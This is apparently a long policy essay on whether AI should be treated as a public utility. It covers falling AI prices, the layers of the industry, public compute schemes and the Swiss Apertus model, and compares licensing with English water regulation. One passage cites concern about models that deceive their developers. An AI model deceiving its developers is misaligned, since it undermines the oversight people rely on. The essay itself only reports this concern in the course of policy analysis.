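A monopolist can keep prices high, so falling prices are some evidence of competition. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

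The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by about 75-fold a year, and by less than 5-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors catch up, which amounts to a short-lived monopoly like those that patents are designed to create.

Other methods give much smaller price declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 advertised prices for 3,208 models. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Zhu compared token prices across models of equal quality. Zhang and colleagues similarly adjusted for quality, speed and other features.

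| What is measured | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given test score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% |
| Price per token, adjusted for quality and other features (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% |
| Price per token, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 52% |
| Price per token of the same model over time (Zhu) | 10% |
| Price per completed task (Zhu) | None recently |

The price of a given model barely changes after its release, and buyers save money mainly by moving to a newer one. The price per task stopped falling because newer models reason at length before answering, which uses more tokens. Roodman and Bye count those tokens too, but they look only for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, and most buyers don't search that carefully. Du also found no steady decline in the prices of the most advanced models. A customer who always wants the best model may therefore save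 little, while one content with last year's performance can get it at a very low price.

The index results suggest that competition helps lower prices, although cheap technology and investors' money can also lower them without much competition. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few months old. Its smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task.

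### Chips, data centers, models and applications

In most countries, one company used to generate electricity, carry it and bill customers for it. From the 1990s many governments separated these activities, because only the wires were a natural monopoly. AI also consists of several businesses. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper by Sitaraman and Pascal, divides it into hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. The table compares these layers with a water network.

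| Layer | Cost of adding a supplier | Life of the assets | Tie to a place | Switching supplier | Technical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water network | A second set of pipes | Decades | Complete | Impossible without moving house | Slow |
| Chips | Billions of dollars, more with a factory | About five years in use | Few factories, worldwide sales | Slow, because software needs rewriting | Fast |
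| Data centers | About $38 billion for a very large one | Decades for buildings, about five years for servers | Fixed site, distant customers | Takes planning | Fast for servers, slow for buildings |
| Models | Billions at the frontier, far less behind it | Months | None | Often easy | Very fast |
| Applications | Low for simple products | Varies | None | Easy until a business depends on one | Fast |

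Chips come closest to a monopoly. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Nvidia's position in chip design is less secure. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which helps produce Google's own AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Goldstein and Salib agree that the chip business is much more concentrated than the model business. But public operation of a country's AI models would not change who makes the chips.

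A data center that draws a gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Data centers are not a natural monopoly despite this high fixed cost, because a second one does extra work once the first is full. A second water network under the same street would carry only water that the first could have carried. Servers make up 60 percent of a data center's total cost of ownership, and companies write them off over five or six years. Only the power line that connects the site to the grid is a natural monopoly in the same sense as a water main.

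Scale gives model developers a cost advantage, but models lose their value so quickly that a developer has to win its position again every few months. Applications, such as a program that answers a shop's customers, can run on whichever model is cheapest. They become hard to replace for ordinary business reasons, for instance because they hold a company's records and its staff know how to use them.

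McGaughey's test for public ownership is whether newcomers can get what they need to compete, and the result differs across layers of the AI industry. A newcomer can easily build an application. It can also build a model slightly behind the frontier for much less money than the leaders spend, but it would struggle to get enough chips to overtake them and would be very unlikely to replace TSMC.

### The case for treating AI as a utility

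Many people who compare AI with utilities worry about power and safety as much as about costs. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* argues that the models behind AI products share characteristics with electric infrastructure, and points to models that could help people build biological weapons or that deceive their developers. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to consider rules on price, quality and equal access for the most advanced models.

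Sitaraman and Pascal propose both public operation and utility-style regulation. The government would build its own data centers and models, alongside private ones, and hire its own experts. It would also apply three rules that have long governed American infrastructure. Companies in one layer of the AI industry could not own companies in another, suppliers would have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the law would limit foreign ownership. As an example of the first rule, they cite the American law that barred railroads from owning the coal they carried. A railroad with its own mine could have charged competing mines so much to carry their coal that they closed.

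None of these rules requires AI to be a natural monopoly. A few companies that control an essential input could do the same damage as a monopoly.

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration within several layers of the AI supply chain and across them. Google designs chips, runs data centers, builds models and sells applications. It also rents computing capacity to other developers, so it could favor its own models when capacity is short. But Google's chips are also one of the main alternatives to Nvidia's, and its own models provided much of the early demand for them. A rule that strictly separated the layers could protect competition in models but weaken it in chips.

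Goldstein and Salib object more strongly to regulating prices and quality as if AI were a utility. A water regulator knows roughly what good service will look like in ten years, but nobody knows which AI research will succeed. Goldstein and Salib would therefore let many companies make large bets, most of which will fail. They also doubt that a public developer would add much competition, because private investment is already enormous and skilled researchers are scarce. These arguments are persuasive about prices but apply much less to safety.

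Other critics point out that utilities have to operate where their customers are, while AI supply chains are global. An AI developer can escape a price limit by training its next model in another country, and foreign competitors can keep improving while a regulated developer slows down. Even Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, describes DeepSeek as a small Chinese firm that matched or beat the American giants with a fraction of their resources.

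The objection that companies can relocate is a good one against rules about where and how they build AI, but a weaker one against rules about what they sell. Customers stay where they are, so a country can set conditions for selling a model there, as it does for imported cars. Published weights are harder to control this way because anyone can download them. Public ownership would also give a government limited control. A city that owns its water network controls all the piped water its residents use, but a government that owned one AI developer would have no control over the models its citizens got from others.

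### Energy grids and energy retailers

Cities have run both the part of the energy business that is a natural monopoly and a part that isn't. Hamburg and Berlin bought back their electricity grids. Households there can't switch to other wires, and German regulation lets a grid company recover its approved costs plus a return. Public ownership had no measurable effect on the productivity of German grids.

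Some British councils entered retail supply instead. An energy retailer buys gas and electricity on the wholesale market, pays the network owners to deliver it, and bills the customer. It needs no wires of its own, and customers can switch to a competitor online. Nottingham's council launched Robin Hood Energy in 2015 as a non-profit supplier to help poorer households. By 2020 the venture had cost the council about £38 million, more than £100 per resident, and its customers had moved to British Gas, a large private supplier. Bristol's council put more than £35 million into its own supplier, Bristol Energy, which never made a profit. The council sold it in 2020.

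A retailer has little room for error. Suppose it has 100,000 customers who each pay £1,000 a year, and it expects a 2 percent profit, or £2 million. If wholesale energy makes up half the bill and the retailer pays 6 percent more for it than its competitors do, the extra £3 million turns that profit into a £1 million loss. Raising prices would drive customers away. Nottingham's auditor also found that the council had been slow to recognize the risks and that the company's board lacked industry expertise.

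Private suppliers failed in this market too. About 30 British suppliers collapsed in 2021 and early 2022, when wholesale gas prices soared. One was Together Energy, which had bought Bristol Energy's household customers and was half owned by another council, Warrington. Public retailers can also do well. Many German municipal utilities compete with private companies to sell electricity, and Stiel and colleagues found that ownership made no detectable difference to productivity in electricity retail. But many of those utilities inherited their customers from a time when suppliers had local monopolies, while Nottingham and Bristol had to win theirs.

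A public AI model for general use would be closer to Robin Hood Energy than to Hamburg's grid. It would have to attract customers who could leave at any time and, unlike an energy retailer, pay for a new model every few months or fall behind. Chattanooga's broadband service also competes with private companies, but its fiber network will last for decades.

On the other hand, Robin Hood Energy sold the same electricity as its competitors, so it could compete only on price, service and trust. A public AI model could offer something that private developers neglect, such as better performance in a language with few speakers. A government could also guarantee demand by requiring its own agencies to use the model. If the model was worse than private ones, public services would then be slower or poorer, which would be harder to see than a loss in a company's accounts.

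## Public compute and public models

Governments have spent much more on computing capacity than on AI models of their own. When a government provides public compute, it lends machines to universities and companies, which decide what to build and are responsible for the results. If a hospital's researchers train a faulty diagnostic tool on a public supercomputer, the fault is mainly theirs. But the government has to answer for a public model's output, because it, or a body it funds, decides how the model is trained and which requests it refuses.

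### The main public compute schemes

The table compares five schemes as of late 2026.

| Scheme | Capacity | Budget | Operator | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 19 sites, about 25,000 chips at the largest | €2.6 billion | Mostly public supercomputing centers | Researchers, public bodies and companies |
| EU AI gigafactories | None yet; at least 600,000 chips if all seven go ahead | Up to €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money | Consortia led by private companies | Public users for a guaranteed share, paying customers for the rest |
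| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Machines lent by agencies, universities and companies | $35 million over five years for coordination | San Diego Supercomputer Center | Researchers and educators |
| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | 6,472 chips in April 2026, plus a newer machine at Cambridge | Up to £2 billion by 2030, including a separate national supercomputer | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | Researchers, small companies and public bodies |
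| California's CalCompute | None | None as of May 2026 | Undecided | Undecided |

The European schemes belong to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. An AI factory pairs such a machine with staff who help small companies use it free of charge, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The gigafactories are still out to tender. Four would have at least 75,000 chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), each would have three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factory. These figures imply that the most powerful AI factory has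 about 25,000.

The American scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, mostly matches researchers with machines that other organizations own. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) has awarded $35 million for a permanent operations center, but GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* notes that the money pays for coordination, not machines. More than 25 private partners take part, according to NSF, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). Their contributions supplement a small budget, but a researcher whose findings might embarrass one of these companies may also depend on its goodwill.

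Britain bought its own machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists these same chip counts for both July 2025 and April 2026, although the government plans to expand this computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. A newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, opened to its first users in August 2026, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. The next large step is a £750 million supercomputer, whose first phase is expected to open in early 2028, according to *Expression of Interest* (2026) from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry.

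CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no machines yet. A state law of September 2025 set up a 14-member consortium to plan it, but the project starts only if the legislature funds it. The legislature had not done so by May 2026, according to *Primary Documents*, a page on a campaign coalition's website. The consortium's plan is due on January 1, 2027. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reported that at the start of December the consortium was still preparing its assessment of the state's computing resources. Some of the state's public colleges are already building their own data centers and AI products to save money and reduce the risk to their data, according to Echelman's *Why some California colleges are creating their own AI data centers* (2026).

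### Who gets time on the machines

Researchers have to apply for time on a public supercomputer, whereas households can use tap water whenever they like. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes several ways to apply. First-time users can get up to 10,000 chip-hours to use within three months, enough to run about five chips continuously. Small companies developing a product can get 20,000. Projects have to take place in Britain and aim to benefit it.

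Projects in favored subjects can get larger allocations. A call that closed in July 2026 offered each project up to 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI for work in areas such as medicine and nuclear fusion, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*. The maximum is equivalent to 160 chips running continuously for a year, or about 3 percent of the machine.

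Rules on who may use public computers give a government some influence over what people build. A university or partnership will host the £750 million supercomputer, but DSIT will set the policy on who may use it. The department could require users to document their safety tests. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for public AI, suggests making access for outside auditors a condition of public funding. Companies can often revoke auditors' access now, and auditors can't always tell whether they are testing the model that customers use. A public funder could require fixed model versions and independent hosting. But such conditions affect only developers who need public computers or money, and the leading AI companies currently don't.

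### Gigafactories as purchase contracts

Private companies would run the gigafactories, so the sites would not be publicly operated even though governments would help pay for them. The EU and its member states would promise to buy computing time. The EU can commit up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026). If the equipment costs €4 billion, the EU could commit up to €680 million, and an equal sum from the states would bring the public share to about a third.

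Berlin guaranteed its water investors a return on their capital. The gigafactory contracts are a better deal for the public in one respect, because governments get computing time for their money. But if the contracts fix a price for several years, public buyers could be paying well above the market rate once newer chips make the old ones less useful.

The operators also need other customers. The tender allows large foreign cloud companies to be among their main customers, and these companies may run their share of the site outside the sovereignty rules that cover the rest. Open Future, a think tank that favors public digital infrastructure, points out that the companies with enough demand to make a site profitable probably include those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Bidders must, however, show how they would widen their customer base over time. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven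 AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) notes that the chips will still be American.

Much of the public money is uncertain too. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on a budget its members have not yet agreed on. Bids were originally due on November 12, 2026, but EuroHPC JU later gave one group of bidders until February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their own budgets. EuroHPC JU expects sites to open within 18 months of selection, which could mean the second half of 2028. Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other firms have formed a consortium to bid for a Nordic and Baltic site, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

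### Public and private spending

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Alphabet planned up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Amazon's plan comes to about $600 million a day. At that rate, Britain's £2 billion would last less than five days, and the €10 billion that European governments might spend on gigafactories less than three weeks.

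This comparison is a little unfair, since Amazon also builds warehouses and its data centers serve paying customers worldwide. A fairer test is whether public compute could support even one frontier developer. The full €30 billion planned for the gigafactories, most of it private, would pay for less than a year of Anthropic's computing, which recently cost nearly $10 billion a quarter. Britain's planned supercomputer would draw 20 to 30 megawatts, about 3 percent of what the largest private data centers use.

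Much useful research needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. A team that wants to know why a model gives false answers can often work with published weights on a few chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that Tan and colleagues describe, lets researchers remotely examine and alter the inner workings of shared open models, so they don't each need their own machines. Public compute at its present size can do a lot for this kind of work, but the British and American schemes could not pay to train a frontier model even if they turned away every other user.

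### Apertus and other public models

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and excluded websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them. They published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which is much more than most private developers publish.

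A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the larger model needed about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The type of chip that Apertus's developers used performs perhaps 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour of real training. At that rate, the final training run would take about 5 million chip-hours, or roughly $10 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Salaries, experiments and failed runs would cost extra. Isambard-AI, which has the same type of chip, could do the final run in about six weeks. If GPT-5 really cost $1 billion to train, that money would buy 500 million chip-hours at the same rental price, which would take Isambard-AI more than ten years to supply.

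In its developers' tests, the larger Apertus model did about as well on general language tasks as a model of the same size that Meta published in July 2024, but it was weaker at mathematics and coding. The 2025 version is therefore at least two years behind the leading private models of late 2026. Its performance is respectable for a university project on this budget, but few people with a choice would use the model for difficult work.

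A nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, runs Apertus for most of its public users. It offers the model free, using computing capacity provided by donors in several countries. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offers it to businesses. Because public universities made the model but other organizations operate it, it isn't obvious whether the universities, the nonprofit or the donors should be held responsible if Apertus gives someone dangerous advice.

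The largest current European project is OpenEuroLLM, in which 20 institutions are developing open models for many languages. It has received more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers, about twice the estimate for Apertus. It has released smaller models so far, and Tan and colleagues, some of whom receive funding from the project, call their quality "still unremarkable" compared with the best open models from companies. Earlier European efforts produced separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian. Tan and colleagues think splitting the available computing capacity among these efforts left none with enough for a frontier model.

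Public machines have supported some clear successes. LAION, a nonprofit research group, used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that match images or sounds with text. Tan and colleagues report that, at release, these models equaled or beat similar private ones. One that handles sound had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, compared with 6 million for a popular small language model from Meta. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the figures are a poor measure of the number of users. Still, LAION's work suggests that public projects can lead in specialized areas where training costs are low.

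### Whether a public option would guarantee access

Advocates of a public option argue that it would guarantee people access to AI, help regulators learn what AI costs and how developers build it, and set a standard that private companies have to beat.

Most people in rich countries already have access to AI, often for free, but Tan and colleagues argue that companies can withdraw it. They cite the decision by Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, to end free access to a coding tool in April 2026, and reports that Meta will stop publishing the weights of its new models. This is a fair point about future models, but existing ones are harder to withdraw because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them, though Meta's license lets the company revoke permission.

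Published weights are of little use to someone without the chips or skills to run them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, likewise distinguishes an open license from real access. At the time of the report, the international alliance that certifies digital public goods had not certified any AI system.

Most of the cost of guaranteeing access comes from running the model year after year. Suppose a country of 9 million people offers everyone five tasks a day, and each task costs 1 cent in chips and electricity. That comes to about $160 million a year, or sixteen times the estimated cost of training Apertus once. A wealthy country could afford this, but it would need a permanent budget. The nonprofit that offers Apertus depends on donations, so for now its users have a weaker guarantee of access than paying customers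 with a contract.

Public models may have only a temporary advantage in smaller languages. Swedish researchers built GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT handled Scandinavian languages poorly, but private models have since become fluent in Swedish. The advantage could last longer for a language such as Romansh, which has too few speakers to interest most companies.

The claim about access is strongest if "access" means a decent, stable service that doesn't depend on one company's plans. A government could provide that without training a model, by hosting the best open model available and replacing it when a better one appears. But it would depend on others to publish good weights, and it would be answerable for a model whose training it knew little about.

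### What regulators would learn

After Grenoble stopped running its water service, it could no longer judge the company that took over. A government that has never run AI systems has similar trouble judging AI companies. Staff who operate thousands of chips learn what the chips cost, how often they fail and how much electricity they use. Staff who train a model also learn how much the result depends on choices about data that outsiders rarely see.

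This knowledge is most useful when the public and private services are alike. The auditors in Paris could compare a public operator with its private neighbors line by line because they all supplied the same product. A public body that ran an open model could compare itself in the same way with companies that sell access to that model. If it could serve a million requests for half their price, officials would have good reason to ask why the companies charge more.

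A public developer with 5,000 chips would learn much less about frontier training, because private developers use far more chips and spend heavily on reinforcement learning. Many of their safety problems also appear only in models that can work alone for hours. Someone who had trained a model like Apertus would understand a company's safety report better than a newcomer would, but might never have encountered the problems it describes. The research organizations now working inside OpenAI can observe those problems better, and a government could require such access without building a model.

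In Britain, the staff can pass on what they learn to policymakers fairly easily, because the same ministry oversees the public machines and sets much of the country's AI policy. In Switzerland, where universities built the model, officials would have to consult or hire the people who worked on it.

### Whether a weaker public model can discipline private companies

A public model limits what a private company can charge only if customers would actually switch to it. Let v be the value of a task done correctly. The private model succeeds with probability s₁ and the public model with probability s₂, which is lower, and the public model costs p₂ per task. If a failed attempt costs the customer nothing beyond the price, the most that the private company can charge is

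p₁ = p₂ + (s₁ − s₂)v.

The customer will pay extra for the private model only up to the value of its additional successes. The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how much the limit depends on the task.

| Task | Value if correct | Private success rate | Public success rate | Public price | Highest private price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a routine email | $0.10 | 99% | 97% | $0.001 | $0.003 |
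| Summarize a report | $5 | 95% | 85% | $0.01 | $0.51 |
| Fix a difficult software fault | $200 | 80% | 20% | $0.10 | $120.10 |

A public model well behind the frontier can hold down prices for easy work, but it has little effect on prices for hard work, because a company could charge more than a thousand times the public price and still keep its customers. Competition from other frontier developers keeps those prices down.

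Even on easy work, a public model may add little, because companies already publish weights that are better than those of Apertus, and anyone with chips can sell access to them. A public model would start to hold prices down if companies stopped publishing weights, or if the few businesses that host them started to act together. It is better seen as insurance against those possibilities, which would require spending on salaries and machines every year.

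The Catalan water contracts also weaken the case for public operation to lower prices, because prices fell almost as much when a private contract merely expired as when a town took over the service. Towns needed a date when they could leave and some alternative to the existing company. Most users of AI already have both. Government agencies that have built their systems around one company's model are the customers most like a Catalan council, and they could get much of the benefit by signing short contracts and making sure their software can run on other models. A public model would strengthen their bargaining position only for work that it does nearly as well as the company's model.

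A public model could set a standard for how AI is developed as well as for price. Apertus shows that developers can train a competent model while disclosing its data and respecting website owners' objections, so regulators can cite it when a company says this is impossible. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that public AI can complement regulation by demonstrating good practice. The company can still answer that methods that work for a $10 million model would hold back a $1 billion one, but this would be harder to believe if a public project closer to the frontier used the same methods.

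### Objections to public AI

Critics of public AI say governments can't work at the necessary scale. Tan and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that build or promote public AI, reply that public AI isn't meant to replace private labs. They want countries to pool their resources, and mention proposals for an "Airbus for AI", in which national bodies organized as public utilities would work together. They also argue that governments should redirect the money they already spend on AI towards systems that serve the public better.

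Pooling would help, since Europe's separate national models wasted capacity, but it would not close the gap at current budgets. At $2 an hour, OpenEuroLLM's 10 million chip-hours would cost about $20 million, or 2 percent of $1 billion. Airbus is also an optimistic comparison, because an aircraft design sells for decades, while partners in a public AI project would have to agree on a new model every few months. The gigafactory tender alone has already needed extra time for national budgets.

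Tan and colleagues point to the internet, satellite navigation and the Hubble Space Telescope as public projects that attracted excellent people. But in the early years of those projects, no private company was offering the same engineers many times their salary for similar work. Tan and colleagues also suggest that governments could instead fund nonprofits, which can pay more than civil service rates. Apertus suggests that universities can find enough people to train a good model, but it doesn't show whether they could keep a team competing with the leading companies.

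Reliance on private suppliers is a harder objection to answer. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners in its scheme, and dependence on suppliers can become a form of capture. Britain is at least trying to widen its choice. Of the £750 million for the new supercomputer, £150 million will go to new kinds of chips for running models, through an advance purchase commitment, and another £250 million to other specialized hardware. More than half the budget would therefore help companies other than the established supplier develop alternatives. In return, the government accepts the risk that new chips will be late or difficult to program.

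Public spending can also benefit private companies by making models cheaper. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other companies that publish weights would gain if governments paid to run open models, because the businesses that build products on those models would keep more profit. They present this as a reason for companies to support public AI, but a taxpayer might see it as a reason to charge those businesses.

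Another objection is that a public developer would add one more competitor to a race in which companies already feel pressure to cut safety testing. Tan and colleagues answer five objections to public AI, but not this one. It hardly applies to Apertus, which is two years behind the frontier and so puts no pressure on other developers. The objection becomes serious if a government tries to catch up. A public model good enough to discipline the leading companies would also make them hurry, and ministers who had spent billions on it would be reluctant to delay its release for another six months of tests.

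Tan and colleagues concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers and small organizations can't afford continuous testing and monitoring. Public money could pay for the testing, but no government could recall a dangerous model once it had published the weights and people had copied them. A public developer at the frontier might therefore have to keep its weights secret, and would then lose much of the openness that distinguishes it from a private company.

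Public compute could speed up the AI race sooner than public models would. EuroHPC JU says the gigafactories should support large-scale training of frontier models, and the gigafactories' customers may include companies that compete with the leading American AI companies. Governments could make safety testing a condition of that training, but only for the computing time they buy. For the rest of the capacity, governments would need rules that apply to private developers wherever those developers train their models.

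## Licensing and regulating private developers

Governments have four main ways to control a private company that provides an important service. They can require permission in advance, set rules and inspect the company, limit its prices, or make it pay for harm afterwards. England uses all four on its private water companies, with mixed results. Governments have mostly used rules and lawsuits with AI developers so far, though the heads of the leading companies are now asking for more regulation.

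### What a regulator needs to know

| Method | When it applies | What the regulator or court has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permission in advance | Before training or release | How dangerous a model will be before many people have used it |
| Standing rules with inspection | All the time | Whether the developer does what the rules and its own safety plan require |
| Price control | Every few years | What the service would cost an efficient company |
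| Liability | After harm | What caused the harm and whether the developer was careless |

Requiring permission in advance is the hardest approach to do well, because a regulator can err by approving a dangerous model or refusing a safe one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this requirement could develop from weaker ones. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as companies do before a rocket launch.

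Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator has to rely on the developer's plans and on how much computing power training will use. Belfield accepts that computing power is only a proxy for danger. Governments use it because developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it.

Inspection can catch some evasion. Belfield cites a proposal for auditors to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, so the method protects trade secrets but can't show whether a declared model is safe.

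Liability requires the least foresight, since a court judges harm that has already happened. But it works only if victims can trace the harm to a developer that can afford to pay.

### How England sets water prices

Margaret Thatcher's government privatized the ten regional water authorities of England and Wales in 1989, after clearing their debts and giving them extra cash, as Gopal (2026) recounts in *Renationalising the water industry*. Each company became a licensed monopoly, and a regulator called Ofwat set its prices, normally for five years at a time. Leaving out tax and some adjustments, the revenue a company may collect in a year is

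R = O + D + rV.

O is what Ofwat thinks an efficient company would spend on running the service, D is the part of its past investment the company recovers that year, V is the regulatory capital value (the investment it has not yet recovered), and r is the allowed rate of return. A company that spends less than Ofwat expected keeps part of the saving, so it has a reason to cut costs.

Ofwat can't observe O directly, so it estimates O mainly by comparing the companies. This works only if some are efficient and all report honestly. If Ofwat allows too much, customers overpay, and if it allows too little, the company may put off repairs.

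The companies have invested more than £236 billion since privatization, according to a trade association figure that Gopal cites. They also paid £78 billion in dividends, much of it with borrowed money, and bills rose by 44 percent (a rise that small over 37 years must be after inflation). They have not built a new reservoir since 1992. It is hard to say how much a public operator would have invested. Governments had kept water spending low before 1989, but the same European environmental rules that the private companies had to meet might have forced them to spend more.

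### Debt, sewage and Thames Water

The price formula gave shareholders a reason to favor heavy borrowing. Suppose a company has a regulatory capital value of £10 billion and an allowed return of 5 percent, and can borrow at 3 percent.

| | Half borrowed | 80 percent borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed return | £500 million | £500 million |
| Interest | £150 million | £240 million |
| Left for shareholders | £350 million | £260 million |
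| Shareholders' own money | £5 billion | £2 billion |
| Return on that money | 7% | 13% |
| Left after an unexpected £300 million cost | £50 million | −£40 million |

Customers pay the same however much debt a company has, but a company with more debt is less able to absorb losses when something goes wrong. For many years Ofwat treated the amount of debt as a matter for companies and their investors.

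Thames Water, the largest of them, now has about £20 billion of debt and is close to insolvency. In September 2026 a committee of MPs urged the government to put it into special administration instead of letting its creditors take it over. According to Gopal, those creditors want the company let off its fines. Ofwat fined Thames £123 million in 2025, then let it postpone most of the payment. Fines are much less effective against a private monopoly that can't pay and can't close, as they are against public bodies.

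Regulation of sewage spills in England failed on information as well as enforcement. English sewers have overflows that release untreated sewage into rivers and the sea when heavy rain fills the pipes. Water companies had monitors on about 7 percent of these overflows in 2010 and on all of them by the end of 2023. In 2024 the monitors recorded about 450,000 spills lasting 3.6 million hours in total. Some of those spills were legal, and nobody can tell how many spills occurred before the monitors were installed.

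Regulators also relied on companies to test their own treated sewage. Southern Water manipulated its sampling between 2010 and 2017, so its treatment works seemed to perform better than they did. Ofwat imposed a £126 million package of penalties and customer rebates in 2019, and a court fined the company another £90 million in 2021 for illegal discharges. By contrast, English tap water, which public health inspectors have long watched closely, passes more than 99.9 percent of its tests.

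The British government has had no easy way to replace a bad water company. It normally has to give 25 years' notice to end a company's license, and special administration requires insolvency or a serious breach of duty. In May 2026 Keir Starmer's government announced a Clean Water Bill that would replace Ofwat with a single water regulator. His successor, Andy Burnham, has since made the promised repeal of the ban on public ownership the bill's centerpiece. Repeal would give ministers the option of public ownership, at a cost that depends on what they would owe shareholders.

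AI doesn't need price controls like those on England's water companies as long as customers can switch between developers. An AI license could also be easier to enforce than a water license. Ending a water company's license threatens the supply to every home in its area, but if a regulator refuses permission for a new AI model, customers can keep using the old one. England's experience with water company debt is more relevant to AI, because a developer with large interest payments would find it harder to hold back a product. A licensing agency would therefore have reason to look at a developer's finances as well as its models.

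### AI rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, and it can order a model off the market.

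An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Hospitals and employers have longer to comply, but the delay does not apply to frontier developers' duties.

California's frontier AI law, which also set up the CalCompute consortium, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spends on computing every 13 minutes. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires reports within 72 hours. Neither state requires developers to get prior approval. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes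 that the two states already require part of what the company proposes for the whole country.

There is no comparable federal law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes bills still waiting in committee. The new Congress will be more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who wants light rules. The leading companies did sign a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, 2026.

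The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the federal AI testing center, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. This would stop short of licensing, because CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. The institute thinks that, with about five frontier developers, testing by the government itself could be faster than building a new industry of private assessors.

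### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

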